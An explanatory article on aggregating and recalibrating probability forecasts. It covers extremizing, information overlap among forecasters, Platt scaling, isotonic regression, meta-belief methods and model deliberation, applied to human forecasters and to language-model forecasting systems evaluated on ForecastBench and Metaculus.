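Suppose two analysts both start from a 50% chance that a central bank will cut its rate. Each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if a cut is coming as if one is not, and each moves to 80%. Together, the two pieces of evidence put the odds of a cut at 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. That average would be right if both analysts had found the same piece of evidence.

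Now suppose cuts are rare and both analysts start from 10%. Evidence of the same strength moves each of them to 31%, and the two separate pieces of evidence together support a forecast of 64%.

| Prior | Each analyst's forecast | Right answer if they saw the same evidence | Right answer if they saw separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 31% | 64% |

Extremizing moves the average further in the direction in which the evidence has already pushed it. Most formulas move it away from 50%, which works in the first case. In the second, they would lower the 31%, although the evidence supports 64%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore define extremizing as movement away from the prior, meaning the forecast that everyone would make before seeing any particular evidence. When n forecasters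 hold separate evidence, as the analysts do here,

log odds of the combined forecast = prior log odds + n × (average log odds − prior log odds).

When the forecasters all hold the same evidence, the factor is 1 instead of n. Most real groups need a factor somewhere in between, and you can't work it out from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a coin drawn from a basket holding one fair coin and one with two heads. Two people each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined answer is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips.

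### Why averages are underconfident

In 2010, Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that if forecasters are calibrated but give different forecasts, any weighted average of their forecasts is uncalibrated and stays too close to the base rate. Suppose that events happen half the time and two analysts have independent evidence, each correct on 80% of questions. Each analyst forecasts 80% or 20% and is calibrated. They agree on 68% of questions, where the average is also 80% or 20%, but they are right on 94% of those questions. On the rest they disagree, and the average of 50% is correct. Each analyst has a Brier score of 0.160, the average scores 0.131, and the right combination would score 0.118.

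In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth and explain it in terms of how much forecasts vary. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more widely their forecasts vary around the base rate from question to question. A group that pooled its evidence would know at least as much as its best-informed member, so its forecasts should vary at least as much as that member's. Averaging the members' forecasts reduces the variation instead, and taking the median usually does too.

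The theorem assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging may correct some of that overconfidence, and the combined forecast may not need extremizing.

### Two reasons, and the human evidence

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) distinguish two causes of underconfidence. The first is that the probability scale has ends. If the best possible forecast is 99%, random error can raise a forecast by at most one point but can lower it by many, so errors pull the mean toward 50%. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log odds arguably does too.

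The second cause, which affects all these averages, is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone whose evidence, taken alone, would justify 80% might say 67%, because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. That caution can be right for one person. But if many cautious people hold different evidence, the group has much of what each member was missing, yet its average is still as cautious as a typical member's forecast.

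Baron and colleagues model this caution as multiplying the log odds by a constant below 1. For example, going from 80% to 67% halves the log odds. Dividing by the same constant reverses this, so their correction multiplies the log odds of the average by a factor a. They fitted a to 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, after splitting the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

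| Combined forecast | Best factor | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More expert half, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert half, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert half, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert half, median | 2.34 | 17% |

As the theory predicts, means needed more correction than medians, and forecasts from people who thought they knew less needed more than forecasts from those who thought they knew more. After correction, the mean of the less expert half even had a 6% lower Brier score than the mean of the more expert half. Baron and colleagues chose each factor on the same questions that they used to score it, which overstates the gains. But they fitted only one number per group, so this is unlikely to explain gains of 20% or more, and leaving out any single question hardly changed the factors.

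All the corrections moved forecasts away from 50%. Baron and colleagues also mention later cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

### How overlap determines the amount

The 2015 model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar connects the factor to information overlap. As in the 2021 model of bias, information and noise, an event happens if a pool of many small pieces of evidence has a positive total. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. For n forecasters, the best factor is

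g × √((1 − δ)/(1 − gδ)), where g = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ).

The expression for g is the same as Kish's formula for how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth, with information overlap in place of the error correlation. The factor multiplies the average of Φ⁻¹(p), a scale much like log odds, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Here is what it implies for five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence and all say 65%:

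| Evidence that each pair shares | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 99.5% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 75% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 69% |
| All | 1 | 65% |

(With no overlap, the factor is above five because the evidence in this model consists of parts of the outcome itself. Pooling it also shrinks the part that remains unknown.)

Even modest overlap in the forecasters' information removes most of the reason to extremize. In this model, though, moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt whenever their information differs. Extremizing can still make the forecast on a particular question worse, because the unseen evidence may point the other way.

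Satopää and colleagues tested the method on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered in the tournament's second year. They estimated δ and λ separately for each question from the forecasts alone, which is possible because well-informed people tend to be further from 50% and people who share evidence tend to agree. The Brier score was 0.132 for the mean, 0.128 for the log-odds pool and 0.123 for the new method.

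The gain is small for a sample of 123 questions, and some of it may not come from extremizing. The model assumes a prior of 50%, but only 23 of the events (19%) happened. Moving an average forecast of 35%, for example, away from 50% moves it toward the base rate, which is the opposite of extremizing as Lichtendahl and colleagues define it.

Comparing forecasters who collaborate with those who don't offers a further check on the theory. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, and they attribute this to teammates who know a lot and share it. The superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 survey worked largely alone, according to Good Judgment. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 technical report on a system discussed below, reports that an extremizing factor of 1.72 would, in hindsight, have worked best for the survey group's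 median forecasts. The two groups differed in other ways too, but the one that collaborated less needed more extremizing, as the model predicts.

Under the formula, a combined forecast needs more extremizing when the forecasters see more of the evidence and their overlap stays the same. But in the Good Judgment data, the combined forecasts of self-described experts needed less. Satopää and colleagues suggest that experts also share more of what they know, which would have to outweigh the effect of seeing more evidence.

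### When to pull a forecast inwards

Shared evidence can make the average too extreme. Suppose two lenders are estimating the chance that the next borrower of a certain type will default. Both start as if they had seen one default and one repayment, which gives 50%. Each then looks at two past loans. The first sees two defaults and says 75% (three defaults out of four, counting the assumed pair). The second sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

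If the four loans are all different, the full record contains four defaults out of six, counting the starting pair, so the right forecast is 67%. If one loan was in both samples, it must have been a default, because the first lender saw only defaults. The full record then contains three defaults out of five, so the right forecast is 60%. That is closer to the prior than the average is, because the average gives the shared default too much weight.

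The example and the explanation of its two opposing effects come from Lichtendahl and colleagues, with the example adapted here. Every forecast includes the prior, so averaging two forecasts counts it twice, and removing the extra copy moves the result away from the prior. Every forecast also includes the shared evidence, and removing the extra copies of that evidence weakens or reverses the shift.

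Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a method that learns the prior and the weights from past outcomes. They used data on more than a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The forecasts came from three machine-learning algorithms trained on the same records, and the method was more accurate than existing ways of combining them. A formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% uses the wrong reference point when base rates are this low. The researchers expect algorithms trained on the same data to pick up similar features, so large overlaps among them should be common.

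### Where the square root of 3 comes from

A developer with no past outcomes to learn from might want a factor that is reasonably safe for any degree of overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived one. They consider experts who estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth, and combine the estimates by

combined estimate = prior + d × (average estimate − prior).

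They then look for the d with the best worst-case guarantee. To get a useful one, they have to exclude some situations. For example, if two people each see a different one of two coin tosses and forecast whether the tosses differ, both will say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume, roughly, that an additional expert's evidence adds less when more is already known.

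The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between the factor of 1 that suits experts with identical evidence and the factor that suits experts with independent evidence, which may be as large as the number of experts. With five experts, the method guarantees at least 41% of the improvement over the prior that knowing all their evidence would allow. Plain averaging guarantees 34%, and picking an expert at random guarantees 20%.

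The factor thus multiplies the distance from the prior on the scale of the estimate itself, not in log odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, describes the method the same way. Neyman and Roughgarden note that extremizing probabilities is "not our setting". Their proof does cover a yes-or-no event if the outcome counts as 1 or 0, but the factor then applies to the probability itself, so the result can exceed 100%.

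Builders of forecasting systems have used √3 differently. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites Neyman and Roughgarden for the value, but the system it describes multiplies the log odds of its combined forecast by √3, which moves the forecast away from 50% whatever the prior is.

| What the factor of √3 multiplies | Prior 50%, average 80% | Prior 10%, average 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the prior, in probability (the theorem) | 102%, so 100% | 46% |
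| Distance from the prior, in log odds | 92% | 55% |
| Log odds, as in *AIA Forecaster* | 92% | 20% |

The second and third methods agree only when the prior is 50%. The theorem guarantees neither, so multiplying log odds by √3 has to be justified by its results. *AIA Forecaster* reports better scores with this correction, but a correction can also work because the individual forecasts were too cautious, regardless of what evidence they shared.

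Extremizing can push forecasts away from a starting point other than 50%. Murphy fits a correction to past outcomes that multiplies the log odds by a constant a and adds a constant b. A forecast whose log odds equal b/(1 − a) stays the same, and if a is above 1, all others move away from it. With a = 1.73 and b = 1.61, this starting point is 10%. Murphy also tries a separate added constant for each source of ForecastBench questions, so that each source can have its own starting point.

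### Finding the prior by asking about other people

Sometimes the prior is unknown because nobody has a record of similar questions. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, estimate it by asking each person to forecast the event and also guess the average forecast of the others. They call this guess a meta-prediction. It reflects a metabelief, the economists' term for a belief about other people's beliefs.

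In the example with a 10% prior, suppose each analyst in a large group has separate evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Those with favorable evidence say 31%, and those with unfavorable evidence say 2.7%. An analyst at 31% knows that many others probably saw unfavorable evidence, and should guess that the other analysts' forecasts average 13.5%. An analyst at 2.7% should guess 8.8%. Both guesses are closer to the prior than the analysts' own forecasts are. An analyst with no evidence would say 10% and expect the others to average 10% too.

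The prior is therefore the point at which forecast and guess coincide. Peker and Wilkening fit a straight line,

guess about others = b₀ + b₁ × own forecast,

and estimate the prior as b₀/(1 − b₁). Here the line has b₀ = 0.083 and b₁ = 0.168, which gives 0.10. They then move the average forecast away from that point in log odds. The method works on a single question, but only if the forecasters differ. If everyone gives the same two numbers, there is no line to fit.

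In the 2022 version of the paper, Peker and Wilkening assembled 910 tasks with about 80 to 100 people each. In most, people judged whether a scientific statement was true. Others concerned state capitals, art prices and American football. A typical trap was a statement that a state's largest city is its capital, a mistaken belief that many people start with. The method generally produced better-calibrated forecasts than several other methods that use guesses about other people. Someone already knew the answers to these tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would work on future events.

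The idea of using such guesses goes back to the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. It pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted, and also when they predict the group's answers accurately. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. An honest answer is therefore the most likely to be surprisingly common, and it has the highest expected payment if everyone else is honest. Prelec and colleagues later used the same comparison to find correct answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes", and those who know better expect to be outnumbered. The answer "no" is then more popular than the group predicted, even if most people say "yes".

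A language model's guess about others probably doesn't carry the same information. The method requires forecasters who have private evidence and understand what evidence the others might have. Several draws from one model given the same articles have no private evidence. If each draw predicts that the others will agree with it, the line has a slope of 1 and never crosses the point the method needs. If every draw gives the same guess, the formula returns that guess as the prior. A model asked what people will say may know about a popular misconception from its training text, but knowing what people believe doesn't reveal what evidence the other draws were given.

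Agents that search separately come closer to meeting the requirements, although each would have to judge what the others were likely to find. Developers can also estimate the prior more directly than is possible with people. They can ask the model for a forecast without showing it any articles, as LEAP does when it lacks historical data. Comparing this estimate with the one from the agents' guesses would show whether the guesses add anything.

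### What the theory predicts for models

If ten draws from one model are based on the same pages, their evidence overlaps almost completely, so the theory's argument from separate evidence doesn't justify extremizing their average. The first reason from Baron and colleagues still applies, because random variation pulls a mean of probabilities toward 50%, but using the median or the log-odds pool largely avoids this. The model may also be too cautious on every draw, in which case its forecast needs extremizing even if there is only one draw.

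The agents in *AIA Forecaster* run their own searches, so one may find a decisive fact that the others miss. This justifies some extremizing in principle. The formula of Satopää and colleagues gives a factor near √3 for ten such agents if each saw a tenth of the relevant evidence and each pair shared a little over half of what they saw. If each pair shared 80%, the factor would be about 1.2. Agents built on one model also share everything it learned in training, and the correlations measured between different models suggest that using different models would remove only part of this overlap.

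Satopää and colleagues count only the evidence a forecaster uses. Two people can read the same article and rely on different paragraphs, and two draws from a model might do the same. Reading the same pages therefore makes a large overlap in evidence likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A developer could test the prediction by generating ten forecasts per question from a single shared search, and another ten from a separate search each. The model, prompt and number of draws would be the same, so caution and random variation should affect both conditions similarly. The developer would then use resolved questions to fit the best factor for each condition, measuring distance from the model's forecast without search. The theory predicts a larger factor for separate searches, with a smaller difference on questions where the searches return mostly the same articles. With 500 questions, each factor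 would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, small enough to distinguish √3 from 1.2 but not 1.2 from 1.1.

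## Recalibrating a model's forecasts against past outcomes

A developer can use a record of resolved questions to correct a system's forecasts, without a theory of what information each forecaster had. If events that the system put at 80% happened 90% of the time, the developer should raise its future forecasts of 80% to 90%. This is called recalibration, and there are two standard ways to do it.

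Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for a type of machine-learning classifier, uses a formula with two constants:

log odds of the corrected forecast = a × log odds of the original forecast + b.

The developer picks the a and b that would have given the best log score on past questions. Forecasts become more extreme if a is above 1 and move toward 50% if it is below 1. The constant b shifts every forecast toward yes or no, so it can offset a bias toward yes.

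Isotonic regression corrects forecasts with a step function rather than a set formula. It chooses the step function that fits past outcomes with the smallest squared error while never giving a higher original forecast a lower corrected one. Suppose a system made 100 forecasts each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the events happened 55, 72, 68 and 93 times. Events forecast at 70% happened more often than those forecast at 80%, so the method merges the two groups, and the corrected forecasts are 55%, 70%, 70% and 93%.

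Neither method can move one forecast past another (as long as a is positive), so neither improves discrimination.

### The same formula as extremizing

When b is zero, Platt scaling of a log-odds pool multiplies the average log odds by a. *AIA Forecaster* shows algebraically that this is the same formula as extremizing away from 50%. Platt scaling corrects a forecaster's habit, such as saying 80% when 90% would be right, which can be detected from that forecaster's record alone. Extremizing, however, restores evidence that averaging loses, so it can be necessary even if every forecaster is calibrated.

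A factor fitted to a pool of forecasts corrects for both the model's tendencies and the effect of averaging. If single draws from a model need a factor of 1.3 and the average of ten draws needs 1.8, the model's tendencies explain roughly the first 1.3 and averaging explains most of the rest. Separating the two is useful when the system changes, because a new model has different tendencies, and switching from separate searches to a shared one changes how much the forecasts' information overlaps.

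### When a correction pays

If events with a forecast of p actually happen with frequency q, only the (p − q)² part of the expected Brier score depends on the forecast. Changing the forecast to p′ therefore changes the score by

(p′ − q)² − (p − q)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2q).

An upward move is an improvement only if q is above (p + p′)/2, the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. The table applies this rule to the factor of √3 that some systems use.

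| Original forecast | After multiplying log odds by √3 | Frequency needed to break even | Gain if the new forecast is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 81% | 76% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 0.006 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% | 0.002 |

The last column also shows the loss if the original forecast was exactly right. Most of the possible gain or loss comes from moderately confident forecasts. Under the log score, the break-even frequency for an 80% forecast is slightly higher, about 87%.

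### Conflicting results

*AIA Forecaster* makes the strongest published case for a fixed correction. Its developers tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, using OpenAI's o3 model. Without correction, the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Method | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted to the same question set | Fitted to an older question set |
|---|---|---|---|
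| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

For the middle column, the developers left out each question when fitting its correction. The older set came from the 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues. When fitted to this set, Platt scaling kept a little over half of the gain and isotonic regression kept almost none.

The score of 0.1076 may overstate the benefit of the correction, because it comes from the complete system, in which another model also reviews the ten forecasts. That review alone lowered the score to 0.1125. But extremizing the log-odds pool without the review still lowered it to 0.1085. Most of the gain in the forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80% also fits the break-even table.

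Metaculus reported a larger effect for the bots in its tournaments. Platt scaling improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on binary questions from the first half of 2025 and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both clearly significant. Many of the entrants were hobbyists, so their bots may have made more of the errors that Platt scaling corrects.

When developers compare a corrected system with people, they should correct the people's forecasts too. In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues announced a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, and 0.0934 after Platt scaling. The human crowd scored 0.0952 without that correction, so the system beat the crowd only because its own forecasts were corrected. *AIA Forecaster* makes the fairer comparison, and its system stayed ahead of the superforecasters' median even when their forecasts were corrected by the factor that gave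 them the best score.

Two newer studies found no benefit. Murphy fitted Platt scaling to Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on 400 ForecastBench questions and found no statistically detectable overall gain. The test design favored the correction because it left out only one forecast at a time, so forecasts of the same event for other dates could remain in the data used for fitting.

Yuan and colleagues tried the same fixed formula, multiplication by √3, on GPT-5.1's forecasts. It worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made contradictions larger. For example, forecasts of 70% for an event and 45% for its negation add up to 115%, and after the correction they add up to 123%. The squared error for such pairs rose by 61%.

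### Why the results differ

Chance explains part of the conflict. The size of the changes and the number of questions suggest a standard error of roughly 0.003 for the gain in *AIA Forecaster* and 0.0025 for the loss that Yuan and colleagues found. The loss is about one standard error from zero, and the two results are a little over two standard errors apart.

GPT-5.1 may still have needed some correction despite the loss. For an 80% forecast, the break-even frequency of 86% corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. If the best factor was 1.2, for example, a small correction would have helped, but √3 was too large. In hindsight, the best factor for the system in *AIA Forecaster* was 2.27, so no single value would have suited both. Murphy's result is stronger evidence against correcting a particular model, because the factor there was fitted to the data.

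The two tests also differed in that *AIA Forecaster* applied √3 to the average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues applied it to single runs. Averaging ten runs would have improved their uncorrected score by 0.010, compared with 0.004 for o3, which implies that the variance between runs was more than twice as large for GPT-5.1 as for o3. Near 50%, multiplying the log odds by √3 triples this variance, so some of the damage to the score probably came from amplifying noise that averaging would have removed. Applying √3 to the average of ten GPT-5.1 runs would test this.

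Market prices are another possible explanation. If a model is given a well-calibrated price and stays close to it, its forecasts need less correction. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Murphy found that Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 1.48 points when the model was given no market prices and by 0.72 when it was given them. (One point equals about 0.006 in Brier score at this level.) But prices can't explain GPT-5.1's result, since Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites and the correction still didn't help.

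The mix of questions may matter more. Only 76 of the 498 questions in *AIA Forecaster* came from prediction markets, and the rest from databases. The other two studies weighted the two kinds equally. If models are mainly too cautious on database questions, a correction would appear more effective in *AIA Forecaster*. Separate results for each source would show whether this is the case.

There is only weak evidence for the most popular explanation, that newer models hedge less. It fits o3, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these are only three models, and they were tested with different search tools and questions. It also doesn't fit some older models, which were already overconfident.

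### Whether training on human feedback causes hedging

*AIA Forecaster* reports that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because training on human feedback rewards answers people prefer. It also reports that changing the prompt did little to prevent this. The paper gives two examples from o3, both about events that happened.

In the first, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, considered 62% and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low. In the second, o3 forecast whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-meter freestyle would survive until August 20, 2024, and lowered its probability from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The Paris Olympics took place during that period, so a 3% chance of a new record was not excessive. The record survived,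 so the one-point reduction worsened o3's Brier score by 0.0005.

The correction's success is better evidence that the system was too cautious. However, the correction applies to an average of ten runs, and averaging can make a forecast too cautious even when the individual runs are not.

Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that training on human feedback left token probabilities overconfident, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* reports overconfident stated probabilities from chat models including Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Human feedback may still cause hedging in some models or on some questions. Researchers could test this by giving the same articles to one model before and after this training and fitting a correction to single sampled forecasts from each version.

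### Correcting each source separately

A system can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on every kind of question it answers. Suppose it forecasts 80% on 100 questions about elections and 100 about temperatures, and the events happen 70% of the time for elections and 90% for temperatures. The overall frequency is 80%, so a single correction fitted to all 200 questions would change nothing. Correcting the election forecasts to 70% and the temperature forecasts to 90% would improve the Brier score by 0.01.

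Murphy found such errors. Forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. The separate constants for each source correct for this, and a penalty on large constants keeps the correction for a source with few questions close to the common one. For Kimi K2.5, this raised the gain from 0.72 to 0.98 points with market prices and from 1.48 to 1.80 points without them.

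All the sources still share the same a, so the extra constants can correct a bias toward yes or no on one source, but they can't make forecasts more extreme on one source and less extreme on another. That would require a separate a for each source, and more data to estimate them.

### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

A more flexible correction can depend on the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, from May 2026, uses a small language model with one billion parameters as the calibrator. It takes the question and another model's forecast as input, and produces a distribution over the event's probability, built from five beta distributions (a family of curves between 0 and 1). The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

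The calibrator can learn the mean of a distribution from outcomes alone, but not the spread, because a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean of, say, 60% get the same log score whether or not the event happens. The researchers therefore also trained it to match the distribution of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. The resulting spread predicted forecasting errors better than the original models' stated confidence did.

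They trained it on 7,824 questions, fitted the simpler corrections to another 1,917, and tested everything on 1,614 later ones. The last two rows of the table use 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a betting market not included in the training data.

| Forecasts corrected | None | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
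| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-32B on Kalshi | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B on Kalshi | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

The numbers are Brier scores, and this version of Platt scaling multiplies the probability, not its log odds. The gains on the main test are large, but 83% of its events did not happen. Someone who knew this and always answered 17% would score 0.141, which is better than the uncorrected forecasts of Claude Sonnet 4 and both Qwen models but worse than the human crowd's 0.061. Much of the correction probably reflects the fact that most events on these platforms don't happen.

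Platt scaling did not improve the forecasts of Future-as-a-label-32B, which developers had already trained on outcomes with a log-score reward. This suggests that such training can correct much of the miscalibration that a later adjustment would otherwise correct.

A correction can fail on new questions. On Kalshi, Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse than always answering 50%, presumably because it had been fitted to the forecasting errors and base rate on other platforms. The calibrator still helped, perhaps because it uses the question's text and can correct different kinds of question differently. It also improved discrimination, which a fixed curve can't do. After correction, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts ranked a random event that happened above a random one that didn't 74% of the time, up from 72%. The calibrator is therefore partly a second forecaster, though a weak one by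 itself. Without another model's forecast to start from, it scored 0.140, about the same as always answering 17%.

### Capping extreme forecasts

Many developers cap how high or low a forecast can go. Murphy's program keeps forecasts between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if the agent runs out of time before submitting one. Capping limits the error when a misread question or an outdated article makes a model nearly certain of the wrong answer.

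By the same break-even rule, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% improves the expected Brier score if such forecasts fail more than about once in 95 times. It improves the expected log score if they fail more than about once in 157 times. If a system makes few such mistakes, capping its forecasts at 98% does little harm. For an event with a true probability of 99.5%, the cap adds only 0.0002 to the expected Brier score.

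In Metaculus's survey of its fall 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners capped their forecasts. Among the prize winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the score, the highest of any practice in the survey. Successful developers may also have been more careful in other ways, so capping may explain only part of the correlation.

Capping can be combined with a correction that moves moderate forecasts further from 50%, but the cap should come last. If the cap came first, multiplying the log odds of a forecast capped at 98% by √3 would raise it to 99.9%.

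### How much data a correction needs

Platt scaling has only two constants, so it needs fairly little data. With forecasts spread over most of the scale, the standard error of a is about 0.2 after 100 independent questions, 0.09 after 500 and 0.045 after 2,000. Errors in the two constants add roughly 0.003 to the expected Brier score with 100 questions and 0.0006 with 500. With 100 questions, a correction that would lower the score by 0.006 if the constants were known exactly can therefore still improve the forecasts, but one that would lower it by 0.002 probably can't. A developer with a short record can reduce the risk of making the forecasts worse by setting a between 1 and the fitted value.

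Isotonic regression has more to estimate than Platt scaling, and it did worse when *AIA Forecaster* fitted both to about 500 questions. It usually did as well or slightly better in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, which used 1,917 questions. But a larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the wrong platform, as the Kalshi results show.

As with learned weights, a developer may replace a model before its record of live forecasts is long enough to estimate a correction, and a correction for the old model's biases could make the new model's forecasts worse. People can't build a record faster by forecasting old questions, because they usually know how those questions turned out.

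A new model can immediately answer old questions from after its training cutoff, provided the search tool hides later articles. Leaked outcomes would make the model look too cautious and the fitted value of *a* too large. Murphy's system answered 400 old questions five times each in one to three hours, for about $250. At that price, a developer can fit a new correction whenever the model, the prompt or the number of runs changes, using questions from the platform where the system will forecast.

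## Deliberation among models and models that review forecasts

Averages, weights and corrections use only the numbers forecasters report. In the WorldAtlas example, four draws averaged about 64% and the fifth was 28%. No formula can determine from those five numbers whether the fifth draw reflects a decisive fact or a mistake. People settle such disagreements by asking for each other's reasons. Developers have tried this with models, either by having the models read each other's arguments or by having another model review them.

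### How people exchange reasons without following the crowd

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a panel discussion without letting senior or talkative members dominate. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously. An organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds.

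The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version with more discussion. Each member of a group researches the question and gives a private estimate. The members then see the group's estimates, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, and give a second private estimate. The organizer averages the second estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, explains that keeping scores anonymous and not asking for a consensus protects individual judgments from peer pressure.

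Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count per two-minute tow at a certain reef, and the answer was 0.14. During the discussion, one participant realized that an estimate of 60 should have been 0.6, and another turned out to have misremembered where the reef was.

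Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Groups improved less. Their median error fell from 0.031 to 0.027 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, and only about half of the changes to group estimates improved them. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so reconsidering alone might explain some of the improvement.

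The Good Judgment Project's teams worked more informally. About a dozen volunteers shared articles and questioned each other's reasoning online, and each member still gave a separate forecast. Mellers and colleagues reported that in the second year, people in teams scored better than people working alone, with or without training. Those scores compare individuals, and team members could improve by moving toward their teammates' average. Deliberation would not add that part of the benefit to a system that already averages its forecasts.

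### When seeing other estimates does harm

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment with 144 people in which even mild social influence moved people's estimates closer together without reducing the group's error. The truth tended to end up near the edge of the narrower range, so the range would have misled anyone consulting the group. People also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

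Later work found that social influence can help or harm. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depended on how the first estimates were distributed and whether a few people influenced most of the others. Herding was a minor problem in the reef study, where participants changed a median of only three of their 13 best estimates.

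### A supervisor that can search

In the system described in *AIA Forecaster*, ten agents work independently. Each decides what to search for, follows up on what it finds, and writes a forecast with reasons. A supervisor model then reads the reasoning, identifies disagreements, such as conflicting base rates, and runs its own searches to settle them. It writes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If the rating is "high", the system uses the new forecast; otherwise it uses the mean of the ten. It then applies Platt scaling to the result.

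The developers compared this supervisor with simpler methods on 498 ForecastBench questions, before Platt scaling:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| The supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

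Models that only read the forecasts did worse than simple averaging. The developers found from the reasoning that these models gave too much weight to outliers. A model that can't search has to judge an outlier by how convincing the argument for it sounds, while one that can search may be able to check the fact behind it.

The supervisor that searched beat all ten forecasts on 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the reviewer that only read. An average can never do this on a yes-or-no question, because it lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. The supervisor's score is also slightly better than the roughly 0.1135 that averaging unlimited draws would have achieved, which suggests that it corrected some errors the draws shared.

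But the improvement over the mean is only 0.0015, or 1.3%, and could be due to chance. The score for a single random forecast differed by more than that between two of the developers' comparisons (0.1182 and 0.1199). A random pick is noisier than a mean of ten, so this is only a rough guide to the noise in the supervisor's result. The supervisor's gain also doesn't isolate the value of searching. The supervisor could fall back on the mean when its confidence was low, whereas the model that only read the forecasts apparently had to use its own answer every time. With the same fallback, that model might also have scored close to 0.1140.

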